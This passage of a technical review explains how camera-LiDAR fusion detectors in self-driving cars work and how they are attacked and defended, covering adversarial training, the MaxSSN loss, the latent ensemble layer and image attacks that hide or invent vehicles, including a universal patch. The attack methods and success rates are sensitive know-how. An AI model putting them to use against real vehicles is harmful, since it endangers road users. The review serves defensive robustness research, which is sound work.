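# Robust training and fusion-layer designs as defences for multimodal object detectors, and their limits against physical attacks

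## How detectors combine camera and LiDAR, and how they are attacked

An object detector takes sensor data and returns a list of the objects in view, with a category, a position and a confidence score for each. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. A multimodal detector uses more than one kind of sensor, and on self-driving cars these are usually a camera and a LiDAR. A LiDAR fires infrared laser pulses and times their return to measure distance. It produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions, one for each reflection.

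Cameras record colour and texture in fine detail but cannot measure distance directly. LiDAR measures distance well, but its points are sparse and carry no colour. Engineers combine the two, a step known as sensor fusion, mainly because it makes detection more accurate. Security researchers took an interest because a detector with both sensors might also withstand attacks that would fool a detector with one. A printed sticker can make a camera-based detector misread an object but barely affects LiDAR, while a well-timed laser can put false points into a LiDAR point cloud. Whether fusion protects the detector depends on how the network merges the sensor data and on its training data.

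### One car, from pixels and points to a box

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector with few enough steps to follow one by one. Suppose a car is standing 20 metres ahead of a vehicle with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR, the arrangement in nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

An image network turns each camera image, reduced to 256 by 704 pixels, into a grid of 32 by 88 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that encode what the network has extracted from that part of the image. A separate network sorts the points in the point cloud into blocks 7.5 centimetres across and computes features for each block. At this stage the car is represented twice, as a patch of cells in the front image and as a cluster of blocks 20 metres away, and the two representations do not share a coordinate system.

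BEVFusion combines camera and LiDAR features in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the ground seen from above and divided into squares. LiDAR features are easy to place on the map, because the network only has to collapse the height dimension. Camera features are harder to place, because a pixel gives a direction but not a distance. For every image cell, the network estimates how probable each of 118 distances is, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It copies the cell's features to all 118 points along the line of sight and scales each copy by the probability of its distance. For an object 20 metres away, a good estimate puts most of the weight near 20 metres. Six cameras produce around two million points per frame, and the network adds up the features of those that fall in the same square. Because the network also estimates the distances from the image, an attacker who alters the image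 can in principle move camera features to another place on the map as well as change their content.

Each square of ground now has both camera and LiDAR features. The fusion layer, which merges them, places the two lists end to end (concatenation), and a few convolutional layers then mix them and compensate for small misalignments. A detection head uses the merged map to mark the likely centre of each object, class by class, and to estimate its size, heading and velocity. For our car, the output is a box on the ground with the label "car" and a score of, say, 0.9.

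Liu and colleagues chose the bird's-eye view because the alternatives lose information. If the network projects LiDAR points into the image, points far apart in space can end up next to each other. If it attaches image features to LiDAR points instead, it discards every feature that no point hits, which is more than 95% of them with a 32-beam LiDAR.

Other detectors combine sensor data object by object. MV3D, an early design that *Multimodal Fusion and Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats as representative, proposes candidate boxes from the LiDAR's bird's-eye view, then gathers features for each box from all the views. A car that is absent from the point cloud therefore gets no candidate box, even if the camera captures it. TransFusion also starts from LiDAR detections and, according to *FastBEVFusion* (2026), uses them as queries to fetch matching image features.

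### Early, late and rule-based fusion

Early fusion merges sensor data at the network's input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a simple version by converting the point cloud into two extra image channels and giving the detector a five-channel image. Late fusion merges the data after each sensor's input has been processed separately. In the late-fusion version of the same detector, two networks extract features independently, and their outputs are combined just before the layers that predict the bounding boxes.

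Many authors add a middle category, feature-level fusion, but they use the labels inconsistently. *End-to-End 3-D Spatiotemporal Perception with Multimodal Fusion and V2X Collaboration* (2025) classifies the detector AVOD as early fusion, while *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, by Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), classifies it as feature-level fusion. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, treat all feature-level fusion as "early", whereas Wang and colleagues call it "late" when features are joined. A finding that one type is more robust than the other therefore means little unless the reader knows where in the network the merging happens.

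Rule-based fusion is a form of late fusion in which a complete detector runs on each sensor and hand-written rules combine the resulting boxes. A typical rule, given as a formula in *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), projects the LiDAR box into the image and pairs it with a camera box if the two overlap enough. Other rules decide which sensor has priority. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that engineers can debug such a system more easily, swap its parts and write safety measures directly into it. It also keeps working if one sensor drops out, although *DecoratingFusion* (2025) notes that it merges information at the coarsest level and often performs poorly. When Cheng and colleagues wrote, the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware used rules of this kind, while research detectors had mostly moved to feature-level fusion.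 An engineer can read the rules to find out what happens when the sensors disagree, whereas in a trained fusion layer that behaviour depends on a very large number of weights.

### How researchers score a detector

Many benchmarks judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area or volume it shares with the true box divided by the total the two boxes cover. If a car occupies a rectangle 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector draws a rectangle of the same size 0.8 metres too far forward, the two share 6.4 square metres and together cover 9.6, so the IoU is 0.67. This box would be an error under the rules of KITTI, an older driving dataset, which require an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars, as *CenterNet3D* (2020) explains. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the dataset of the same name, matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead, because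 a slightly misplaced box around a pedestrian may not overlap the true box at all. It uses thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and the car's box would fail only the first.

Average precision (AP) summarises performance over many boxes. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. Take four real cars and a detector that reports four boxes, ranked by score:

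| Score of box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. The simplest calculation adds the precision at each correct box and divides by the number of real cars, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69. The missed car adds nothing to the sum. The KITTI benchmark refines this by reading the curve at 40 recall levels, and the nuScenes benchmark by ignoring the parts where precision or recall is under 10%. mAP is the mean AP over object classes and, on nuScenes, also over the four distances. A detector's clean accuracy is its score on unattacked inputs.

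Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If an attacker tries to hide each of the three cars that the detector had found and succeeds with two, the success rate is 67%. AP falls to 0.25 if the car still detected is the one with score 0.9, but to 0.13 if it is the one with score 0.5, which ranks below the false box. If the attacker instead creates a phantom car with a score of 0.4, AP stays at 0.69 because the phantom ranks below every correct box, even though a vehicle might brake hard for it. Neither measure can therefore replace the other. The success rate also depends on what a study counts as an attempt. In one LiDAR test, Cao and colleagues counted camera-style frames of a recording (107 successes in 108), while Wang and colleagues report no such rate and treat a large drop in mAP as success.

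### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines "slightly" with a set $S$ of allowed changes. Usually, $S$ contains every change that moves no single input value by more than a bound, written ε (epsilon). If pixel values range from 0 to 255 and ε = 2, for example, every pixel may change by up to 2, so a pixel of 120 may end up anywhere from 118 to 122.

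The standard way to search within that bound is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss (its error on the correct answer $y$) with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the error larger. All pixels take a small step α in that direction, and any that have left the allowed range go back to its edge:

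$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and Π for the operation that brings a pixel back into the allowed range. If the gradient stays positive and α is 1, the example pixel goes from 120 to 121 to 122 and then stays at 122. A related method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

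Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner step, the maximum, is an attack. It holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change δ that most raises the loss on a given training example. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the altered examples. Training alternates between the two steps, so the network trains on attacks made for its current weights. If the loss ends up small for every change in $S$, no change in $S$ can cause an error.

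That guarantee does not extend outside $S$, and PGD finds a strong attack without proving that it is the strongest. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search up to 100,000 times on single images and reached similar loss values each time, which suggests that gradient methods seldom miss a much stronger attack. However, they tested classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and these methods suit LiDAR less well. Chandorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, argue that plain FGSM and PGD ignore how sparse point clouds are and how the sensor works. Gradients also do not pass cleanly through the step that sorts points into blocks, and the detector's encoder often filters out noise on single points.

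In a multi-sensor detector, Wang and colleagues give each sensor $i$ its own change $\delta_i$ and bound $\varepsilon_i$. A mask $m_i$ marks the region the attacker may alter, so the input becomes $x_i + \delta_i m_i$. For an untouched sensor, $\delta_i$ is zero. Their adversarial training used bounds of 2 units of pixel value for images and 0.3 metres per point for LiDAR. These bounds have no common scale, so any claim that one sensor is "more vulnerable" depends on the bounds chosen.

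### Kinds of attacker

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither and relies on the network's outputs, a substitute model or general knowledge of the sensor. Khan and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who might know the architecture but not the weights. The demanding test for a defended network is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker also knows the defence and optimises against it.

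Attacks also differ in how many sensors they affect and in their goals. A single-source attack alters only one sensor's data, while a joint attack alters data from two or more. A disappearance attack makes the detector miss a real object, and a false-object attack makes it report one that is not there. Hallyburton and colleagues add a case in which the detected box moves, which is both a miss and a false object.

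When weighing the evidence, the most important difference between attacks is how the alteration gets into the data. A digital attack edits the data file, which requires access to the computer. A physical attack changes what the sensors record, using a printed patch, an odd-shaped object or a laser. A simulated physical attack falls between the two: researchers render an object or patch into recorded data under physical constraints but never build it. *ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark in this middle group that adds and removes LiDAR points in real driving sequences according to what laser spoofing can achieve.

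Published work is inconsistent in labelling attacks as physical or digital. Wang and colleagues call an attack "physically realizable" when a mask confines it to the boxes around cars, but the attack edits pixels directly, so it is digital. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists the laser attack of Hallyburton and colleagues as physical. They tried it on real hardware, but ran much of their evaluation on recorded data and in a simulator. Most evaluations in the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed used datasets or simulation, and only some included a physical test.

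### The assumption behind fusion as a defence

Cao and colleagues write that as long as an attacker has not reached every sensor, there is always "a possible MSF algorithm" (multi-sensor fusion algorithm) that can use the untouched one. But the network in the car may not be such an algorithm. Fusion works as a defence only if at least one sensor stays correct and the fused model relies on that sensor when the other is wrong.

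Whether one sensor stays correct depends on the attacker and the physical world. A single object with the right shape can change both the image and the point cloud, leaving no correct source. Even when the camera's data stay correct, they may not help, because a camera cannot tell how far away a car is. False LiDAR points placed along the line of sight to a real car therefore do not contradict the image, and Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this.

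Whether the model relies on the correct sensor is a question about its weights, and a small calculation by Cheng and colleagues shows how it can go wrong. Let the image supply features $a_1, a_2$ and the LiDAR $b_1, b_2, b_3$. A fusion layer that concatenates them computes each fused feature as a weighted sum:

$$c_i = w_{i1}a_1 + w_{i2}a_2 + w_{i3}b_1 + w_{i4}b_2 + w_{i5}b_3$$

If an attack on the image shifts $a_1$ by Δ, then $c_i$ becomes $c_i + w_{i1}\Delta$. Every fused feature with a nonzero weight on $a_1$ changes, even though the LiDAR data are intact. The damage can therefore spread, but how much reaches the final boxes depends on the size of the weights and on the later layers, which might suppress it.

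Ordinary training rewards accuracy on data where both sensors work properly, so it does little to limit those weights. It also determines how much the detector relies on each sensor. Cheng and colleagues collected published nuScenes scores for BEVFusion, which reached an mAP of 0.333 with the camera alone, 0.576 with LiDAR alone and 0.664 with both. These scores suggest that the detector relies more on LiDAR, which would make it less vulnerable to attacks through the camera but more vulnerable to attacks through the LiDAR. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that the benchmark's scoring leaves out objects that returned no LiDAR or radar signal. Finding an object that only the camera recorded therefore does not raise a detector's score, so the benchmark does little to correct the imbalance.

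Fusion still offers some protection. Hallyburton and colleagues found that laser spoofing that ignored what the camera sees succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion detectors. But Khan and colleagues, who found fusion-level defences proposed in 16 of the 48 papers they examined, observe that such proposals often come without evidence. Detecting that the camera and LiDAR disagree is also not enough, because two sensors provide no majority, and Cheng and colleagues regard the choice of which one to trust as unsolved.

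A fusion layer that detects and excludes an altered sensor is meant to make the model rely on the unaltered one, so it cannot help when both are altered. Adversarial training on joint attacks trains the network to interpret altered data correctly. It therefore does not need an unaltered sensor, but it works only against alterations that resemble those in training.

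## Training against a fault in one sensor, and the latent ensemble layer

A camera records little at night, but a LiDAR works as well as it does by day. Because the two sensors record much of the same information, a detector that fuses them ought to survive a fault in only one. Kim and Ghosh (2019) showed in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* that ordinary training does not guarantee this. They proposed two remedies, which can be used separately or together: a training loss called MaxSSN, based on the most harmful single-sensor fault, and a fusion layer called the latent ensemble layer (LEL).

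### Why a perfect model can still fail

The argument begins with a model simple enough to solve by hand. The quantity to predict, $y$, depends on three pieces of information. Only sensor 1 records $z_1$, only sensor 2 records $z_2$, and both record $z_3$:

$$y = \beta_1^T z_1 + \beta_2^T z_2 + \beta_3^T z_3$$

With a camera and a LiDAR, $z_1$ might be colour, $z_2$ depth, and $z_3$ whatever indicates that an object is present at all. The β terms are the true weights. Because $z_3$ reaches the fusion model twice, as a copy $z_3^{(1)}$ from sensor 1 and a copy $z_3^{(2)}$ from sensor 2, the model can divide its weight between the two:

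$$f = \beta_1^T z_1 + \beta_2^T z_2 + g_1^T z_3^{(1)} + g_2^T z_3^{(2)}, \qquad g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$$

On clean data the two copies are identical, so every division gives exactly the right answer. We therefore cannot tell from clean accuracy which one the model has adopted.

When one sensor is noisy, the model's error depends on how much of the shared information it takes from that sensor. Suppose the weights are single numbers, $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = \sqrt{3}$ and $\beta_3 = 2$, and each noisy component has independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Noise in sensor 1 alone causes an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(\beta_1^2 + g_1^2)$, and noise in sensor 2 alone causes $\sigma^2(\beta_2^2 + g_2^2)$. A model that takes all the shared information from sensor 2 has $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 2$, so its expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ when sensor 1 is noisy and $7\sigma^2$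 when sensor 2 is.

This shows that a lopsided model is possible, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution for their linear model divides $\beta_3$ equally. The reason to expect imbalance in deep networks comes from other work. According to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), joint training can become so unbalanced that the fused model performs worse than a model with one sensor.

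Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, worked out what such a preference does to a classifier under attack. If an attacker alters only input 1, the smallest change that can alter the classifier's answer has a size of at least

$$\frac{M}{c_1 \tau_1}$$

Here $M$ is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, $c_1$ is the weight that the fusion step gives to input 1, and $\tau_1$ limits how fast that input's contribution can change when the input does. Training tends to give the preferred input a larger $c_1$, which lowers the bound. The linear model has no counterpart to $\tau_1$, so equal weights would not be enough in a network with, for example, an image encoder much less stable than its LiDAR encoder. Yang and colleagues tested classifiers rather than detectors. On a dataset of video with sound, attacks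 on the audio did more damage than attacks on the picture, both after ordinary training and after three kinds of robust training.

### The MaxSSN loss

MaxSSN stands for "maximum single source noise". To compute it, one adds noise to each sensor in turn, leaves the others clean, and keeps the largest of the resulting losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxSSN}} = \max_i\; \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \epsilon_i, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

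In the linear model, Kim and Ghosh require zero error on clean data and search for the division of $\beta_3$ that makes this loss smallest. The solution has three cases:

- If $\|\beta_2\|^2 \ge \|\beta_1\|^2 + \|\beta_3\|^2$, all the shared weight goes to sensor 1, and the loss is $\sigma^2\|\beta_2\|^2$.
- If $\|\beta_1\|^2 \ge \|\beta_2\|^2 + \|\beta_3\|^2$, all of it goes to sensor 2, and the loss is $\sigma^2\|\beta_1\|^2$.
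- Otherwise the two sensors share it, with

$$g_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\beta_2\|^2 - \|\beta_1\|^2}{\|\beta_3\|^2}\right)\beta_3, \qquad g_2 = \beta_3 - g_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}^* = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\|\beta_1\|^2 + \|\beta_2\|^2}{2} + \frac{\|\beta_3\|^2}{4} + \frac{(\|\beta_2\|^2 - \|\beta_1\|^2)^2}{4\|\beta_3\|^2}\right)$$

The formula in the paper's main text gives only the two fractions for the shared case. The proof in the appendix multiplies them by $\beta_3$, as above.

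In the first two cases, one sensor's private information matters so much that a fault in that sensor is always the more harmful one. Taking the shared information from the other sensor reduces the error, but the model could remove the rest only by giving up accuracy on clean data. In the shared case, the optimum makes the two faults equally harmful. For the example weights, the fraction for sensor 1 is ½(1 + 2/4) = 0.75, so $g_1 = 1.5$ and $g_2 = 0.5$. The table gives the errors for this and other divisions in units of $\sigma^2$.

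| Division of the shared weight | Sensor 1 noisy | Sensor 2 noisy | Both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on sensor 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Even | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| MaxSSN: 0.75 on sensor 1, 0.25 on sensor 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| All on sensor 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The usual method of robust training, which treats all sensors as one input and adds noise to all of them, produces the even division. This division has the smallest error when both sensors are noisy, but its worst error with only one noisy sensor is 4, compared with 3.25 for MaxSSN.

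### Three training procedures

Nobody knows in advance which features in a deep detector carry shared information, so there are no labelled $g_1$ and $g_2$ to adjust. Kim and Ghosh therefore train the whole network, alternating between clean and corrupted batches. They include the clean batches to preserve accuracy on clean data, and they compare three ways of making the corrupted ones.

TrainSSN follows the MaxSSN loss most closely. It runs the detector twice on a batch of scenes, once with only the camera images corrupted and once with only the point clouds corrupted, then updates the network's weights using the larger of the two losses. The next batch is clean. Each additional sensor requires one more run, but there is still only one weight update.

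TrainSSNAlt omits the comparison. It trains on a batch with the first sensor corrupted, a clean batch, a batch with the second sensor corrupted, and another clean batch, then repeats the cycle. TrainASN, the usual method, corrupts all sensors at once in every corrupted batch.

None of these procedures comes with a proof. In the published reviews from NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer asked why TrainSSNAlt should work at all when it ignores the maximum. The reviewer accepted the paper as the first to formalise the problem, with two baseline algorithms "without proof". Kim and Ghosh suggest that alternating may be a good enough substitute for the maximum when there are only two sensors, and that a network free to change all its features has more ways to reach a balance than the linear model does.

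### AVOD and the latent ensemble layer

The experiments use AVOD, a detector that Ku, Mozifian and colleagues designed for speed and for finding small objects (*Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation*, 2017). AVOD turns the point cloud into a bird's-eye-view map with six channels and cells 10 centimetres wide. For each cell, five channels hold the height of the highest point in each of five horizontal slices, and the sixth holds the density of points. Separate feature extractors with the same design process this map and the camera image.

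AVOD then lays out a dense grid of candidate boxes, called anchors, and keeps the 80,000 to 100,000 per frame that contain LiDAR points. It projects each anchor into both feature maps, cuts out the matching regions and resizes them to 3 by 3 cells. It fuses the two crops by taking their element-wise mean. A small network uses the result to score and adjust the anchors, and AVOD keeps 300 of them as proposals when detecting cars. For each proposal, it cuts out larger crops of 7 by 7 cells, takes the mean again, and predicts the final box, heading and class.

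Two details of this design limit how much retraining can help. As in MV3D, a car missing from the point cloud gets no candidate box, regardless of how the network weights its sensors. Ku and colleagues also obtained the same AP for cars, 74.1, with and without the image in the first fusion step, which suggests that car proposals depend mostly on LiDAR.

One weakness of taking a mean is that it combines each image feature channel with the LiDAR channel at the same index, so the two extractors must learn matching channels. The mean also weights both sensors equally, so a fault that shifts an image feature by Δ shifts the fused feature by Δ/2, whatever the LiDAR recorded.

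LEL replaces the mean with a choice of channels. It stacks the channels from all sensors and computes each output channel $j$ as a weighted sum at each position:

$$[\hat z]_j = \phi\Big(\sum_k w_k^{(j)} [z]_k\Big)$$

The index $k$ runs over the stacked channels, and the activation function φ sets negative values to zero. In practice the layer is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels at each position separately. With 32 channels from each sensor, it mixes 64 channels into 32. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to zero. If an output channel has zero weight on every image channel, no fault in the image can reach it through this layer, and features specific to one sensor can pass through without being mixed with the other sensor's. Where an output channel combines several inputs, Kim and Ghosh expect the inputs' errors to partly cancel, as errors do when the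 predictions of several models are averaged.

LEL uses the same weighted sum with which Cheng and colleagues showed how damage spreads through a fusion layer, but sets many of the weights near zero, without controlling which ones. The penalty limits how many channels an output uses but not how many sensors they come from, so a layer that took everything from the LiDAR would be just as sparse. LEL is also defined with a strict limit on the number of nonzero weights, but the experiments used only the softer penalty. One NeurIPS reviewer considered the layer reasonable but not very novel, since it amounts to concatenation and a 1×1 convolution.

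### Results on KITTI

Kim and Ghosh trained AVOD to detect cars on 3,712 KITTI frames and tested it on 3,769 others. They used two kinds of corruption:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 191 for pixel values (on a scale of 0 to 255) and 15 centimetres for each coordinate of a LiDAR point.
- Downsampling, which keeps 16 of the LiDAR's 64 lasers and blacks out three of every four lines of the image.

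Their main score, minAP, is the lower of the AP results measured with noise in one sensor at a time. The table gives AP for three-dimensional boxes at KITTI's "moderate" difficulty, first on clean data and then with the more harmful single-sensor fault.

| Training | Mean fusion, Gaussian noise | LEL, Gaussian noise | LEL, downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 72.7 / 41.8 | 67.7 / 54.0 | 67.7 / 51.7 |
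| TrainASN | 66.7 / 52.7 | 64.8 / 58.3 | 61.8 / 53.5 |
| TrainSSN | 67.1 / 62.1 | 65.0 / 60.4 | 66.3 / 57.9 |
| TrainSSNAlt | 67.6 / 57.6 | 66.4 / 55.5 | 66.1 / 53.3 |

With mean fusion, TrainSSN raised the worst-case score by 20 points and lowered clean AP by 5.6 points. The trade-off was far better for KITTI's "easy" cars, where the worst-case score rose from 47.4 to 71.7 and clean AP fell only from 76.4 to 76.3. The paper's abstract describes the original performance as preserved. A NeurIPS reviewer objected, pointing to the drop at moderate difficulty and to a drop of about 7 points in the bird's-eye-view score. The final version acknowledges a "minor degradation", which seems to understate a drop of 5 to 7 points.

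Compared with mean fusion, LEL raised the worst-case score from 41.8 to 54.0 without any special training, but it lowered AVOD's score with noise in the less harmful sensor from about 64 to about 55. These last two figures are inferred from the gap between the scores with each sensor noisy, which was 22.4 points with mean fusion and only 1 point with LEL. The linear model would predict a similar pattern if the layer had mainly shifted weight between sensors. TrainSSN with mean fusion avoided this loss. It closed most of the gap by raising the lower score and left the higher one at about 66.

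The benefits of the two remedies do not add together. Under Gaussian noise, LEL with TrainSSN had a lower worst-case score than mean fusion with TrainSSN at all three difficulty levels, although the difference for "hard" cars was under a point. With LEL, TrainASN also beat TrainSSN on easy cars, 74.2 to 68.2, the reverse of what the linear analysis suggests. Kim and Ghosh attribute this to LEL's structure, which they believe already handles a single fault well enough for the simpler training to suffice.

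The best evidence for LEL may be in the paper's appendix. AVOD with plain concatenation had the highest clean AP, 74.9, and the lowest worst-case score, 30.3. Since LEL is concatenation with sparse mixing added, the mixing probably accounts for much of the difference between 30.3 and 54.0. The comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra layer.

The paper reports downsampling results only with LEL, so it is unclear whether the layer helps against this fault. TrainSSN clearly helped, raising worst-case AP from 51.7 to 57.9 while lowering clean AP by 1.4 points.

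These networks were also tested on the same kind of corruption they were trained on, and some scores suggest that this matters a good deal. After TrainASN, AVOD with LEL scored 63.5 when both sensors were noisy but 58.3 when noise affected only the sensor where it did more harm. With downsampling instead of noise, the scores were 56.0 and 53.5. A detector that does better with two damaged sensors than with one has presumably adapted to the particular damage it was trained on. The error margins, mostly under half a point, come from five evaluations with fresh random noise. The clean scores have no error margins, which suggests that each method was trained only once, so differences of one or two points between methods may not mean much.

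Later work still trains on single-sensor faults, usually without the maximum. *SARFusion* (2026) lists data augmentation, masked inputs and random removal of a sensor during training among the common methods, and criticises many of them for focusing on predefined corruptions. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that detectors that fuse in the bird's-eye view still lose substantial accuracy when camera or LiDAR data are missing, corrupted or noisy.

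It has also been hard to make detectors equally robust to the loss of either sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with random sensor removal that kept 85% of its mAP when the cameras failed completely but 67% when the LiDAR did. The linear model may explain this gap, because if the LiDAR's private information (especially precise distance) dominates, losing the LiDAR remains the worst fault however the shared information is divided.

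### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Tolerating Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 191, which ruins an image to the human eye, does not make a detector safe from an attacker who changes each pixel by 2, because random changes largely cancel each other. Suppose a score is the sum of $d$ inputs, each with a weight of size $w$. Random changes of typical size $s$ shift the sum by about $ws\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every change push the sum the same way, which shifts it by $wsd$, or $\sqrt{d}$ times as much. A colour image of 256 by 704 pixels has about 541,000 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 735. In this simple model, noise of size 191 shifts the score about as much as a chosen change of 0.26 per value, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

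Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ holds, up to a constant and with high probability, for linear classifiers. It also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes is nearly flat close to the input. They also found that an attacker who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change about 10 times the smallest possible, still far less than random noise requires. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reported that random perturbations must be at least 15 times as large as chosen ones to succeed. Detectors are more complicated than these classifiers, so the factor is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

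A student project, *Improving Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2022), tried this on AVOD with the same KITTI setup. It used FGSM, a single-step gradient attack, to alter the feature maps inside the network. The score of the model trained on clean data fell from 89.33 to 0.05, and that of the model trained on single-sensor noise also fell close to zero. A third model, trained on FGSM perturbations, kept most of its accuracy. The work has not been reviewed. Its results point in the direction the theory predicts, but the near-total collapse probably overstates what changes to the sensor data would do, because an attacker outside the computer cannot edit feature maps.

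Kim and Ghosh consider attackers in an appendix. They replace the random noise in MaxSSN with the most harmful change within a bound ε, and analyse a linear classifier with the same private and shared information. An FGSM attack on sensor 1 lowers the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon(\|\beta_1\|_1 + \|g_1\|_1)$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The analysis therefore uses absolute weights instead of squared ones. For the example weights of 1, 1.73 and 2, the best division is $g_1 = 1.37$ and $g_2 = 0.63$, and an attack on either sensor then lowers the score by 2.37ε.

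They conclude that if neither sensor's private information dominates, ordinary adversarial training on all sensors at once defends against a single-source attack just as well. Their formulas support only a weaker claim. An attack on both sensors can add an error of up to $\varepsilon(|\beta_1| + |\beta_2| + |g_1| + |g_2|)$, which comes to 4.73ε for every division of $\beta_3$ into two non-negative parts. Training against that attack therefore does not favour the balanced division. It might produce one that puts all the shared weight on sensor 2, where an attack on that sensor alone can add an error of 3.73ε. So the case for training on the worst single sensor is, if anything, stronger for attacks than the appendix suggests.

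The appendix contains no experiments with attacks, which the paper leaves to future work. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, which studies such attacks, found that earlier experiments on multimodal robustness had covered only corruptions such as blurring and dropped data.

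## The same defences under deliberate image attacks

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, ran the experiment that Kim and Ghosh had left to future work. They trained AVOD with MaxSSN and LEL, then attacked it by altering the camera image but not the point cloud.

Park and colleagues chose AVOD because it was among the most accurate open-source detectors on KITTI and processes camera and LiDAR data at the same time. They left out detectors that search the image first and then examine only the LiDAR points behind each object found. They considered these trivially vulnerable, since an attack that defeats the image step defeats the whole detector. They attacked the camera because they found LiDAR-only attacks on AVOD too easy to be informative, and because they thought a physical attacker was more likely to target a camera. Their attacker has white-box access but cannot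 change the network or its post-processing.

### Hiding and inventing vehicles through the image

To hide a vehicle, the attack looks for a change δ to the image $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_{b \in B} C(w+\delta, b) + \lambda\, D(w+\delta, w)$$

Here $B$ is the set of possible boxes around the vehicle, and $C$ is the detector's confidence in a box. $D$ is the L2 distance between the altered and original images, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A binary search sets the weight λ. Unlike PGD, this attack has no fixed limit on how much a pixel's value may change; large changes only add to the penalty.

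The attacker doesn't know $B$ in advance. AVOD predicts many overlapping boxes for one car, and non-maximum suppression then keeps only the most confident. If the attack lowers that box's score, a suppressed box can take its place. Park and colleagues therefore attack whichever box is currently visible, then its replacement, and so on until no box around the car reaches the detection threshold. To hide one car without hiding the others, they restrict the change to part of the image and attack the top few boxes together.

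The false-object attack raises the confidence instead. It also needs a second term, with a much larger weight, to make AVOD's first stage propose a box in the chosen place. Park and colleagues kept AVOD's rule that a candidate box must contain LiDAR points, so a false car can appear only where there are some points, presumably from the road, a hedge or a wall.

On 3,000 KITTI scenes, the disappearance attack hid 94.17% of the 10,920 vehicles that AVOD had detected and 97.11% of the 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. On the same scenes, the false-object attack succeeded 89.1% of the time for vehicles and 91.33% for pedestrians and cyclists.

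These attacks compute a new change for every scene, which someone with a printed sticker could not do. Park and colleagues also made a universal patch, a single pattern meant to hide any vehicle. They resized it to fit a marked area on each vehicle and adjusted it one image at a time, carrying the result over to the next image. They repeated this process 25 times. The finished patch hid 64.03% of vehicles. Patches of random noise in the same positions hid none, so covering part of a vehicle was not enough to hide it.

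### Why a detector that relies on LiDAR fails through the camera

Park and colleagues suspected that AVOD relied mostly on LiDAR, although its two branches have the same design. To test this, they paired every image with every point cloud from 600 scenes, which gave 360,000 combinations, all but 600 of them mismatched. They counted a box as correct if it matched an object in the point cloud's scene.

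AVOD correctly identified 91% of the boxes despite the conflicting images, and 19% of the boxes it reported matched no real object. These figures add up to more than 100% because the first is apparently a share of the real objects, like recall, while the second is a share of the boxes AVOD reported.

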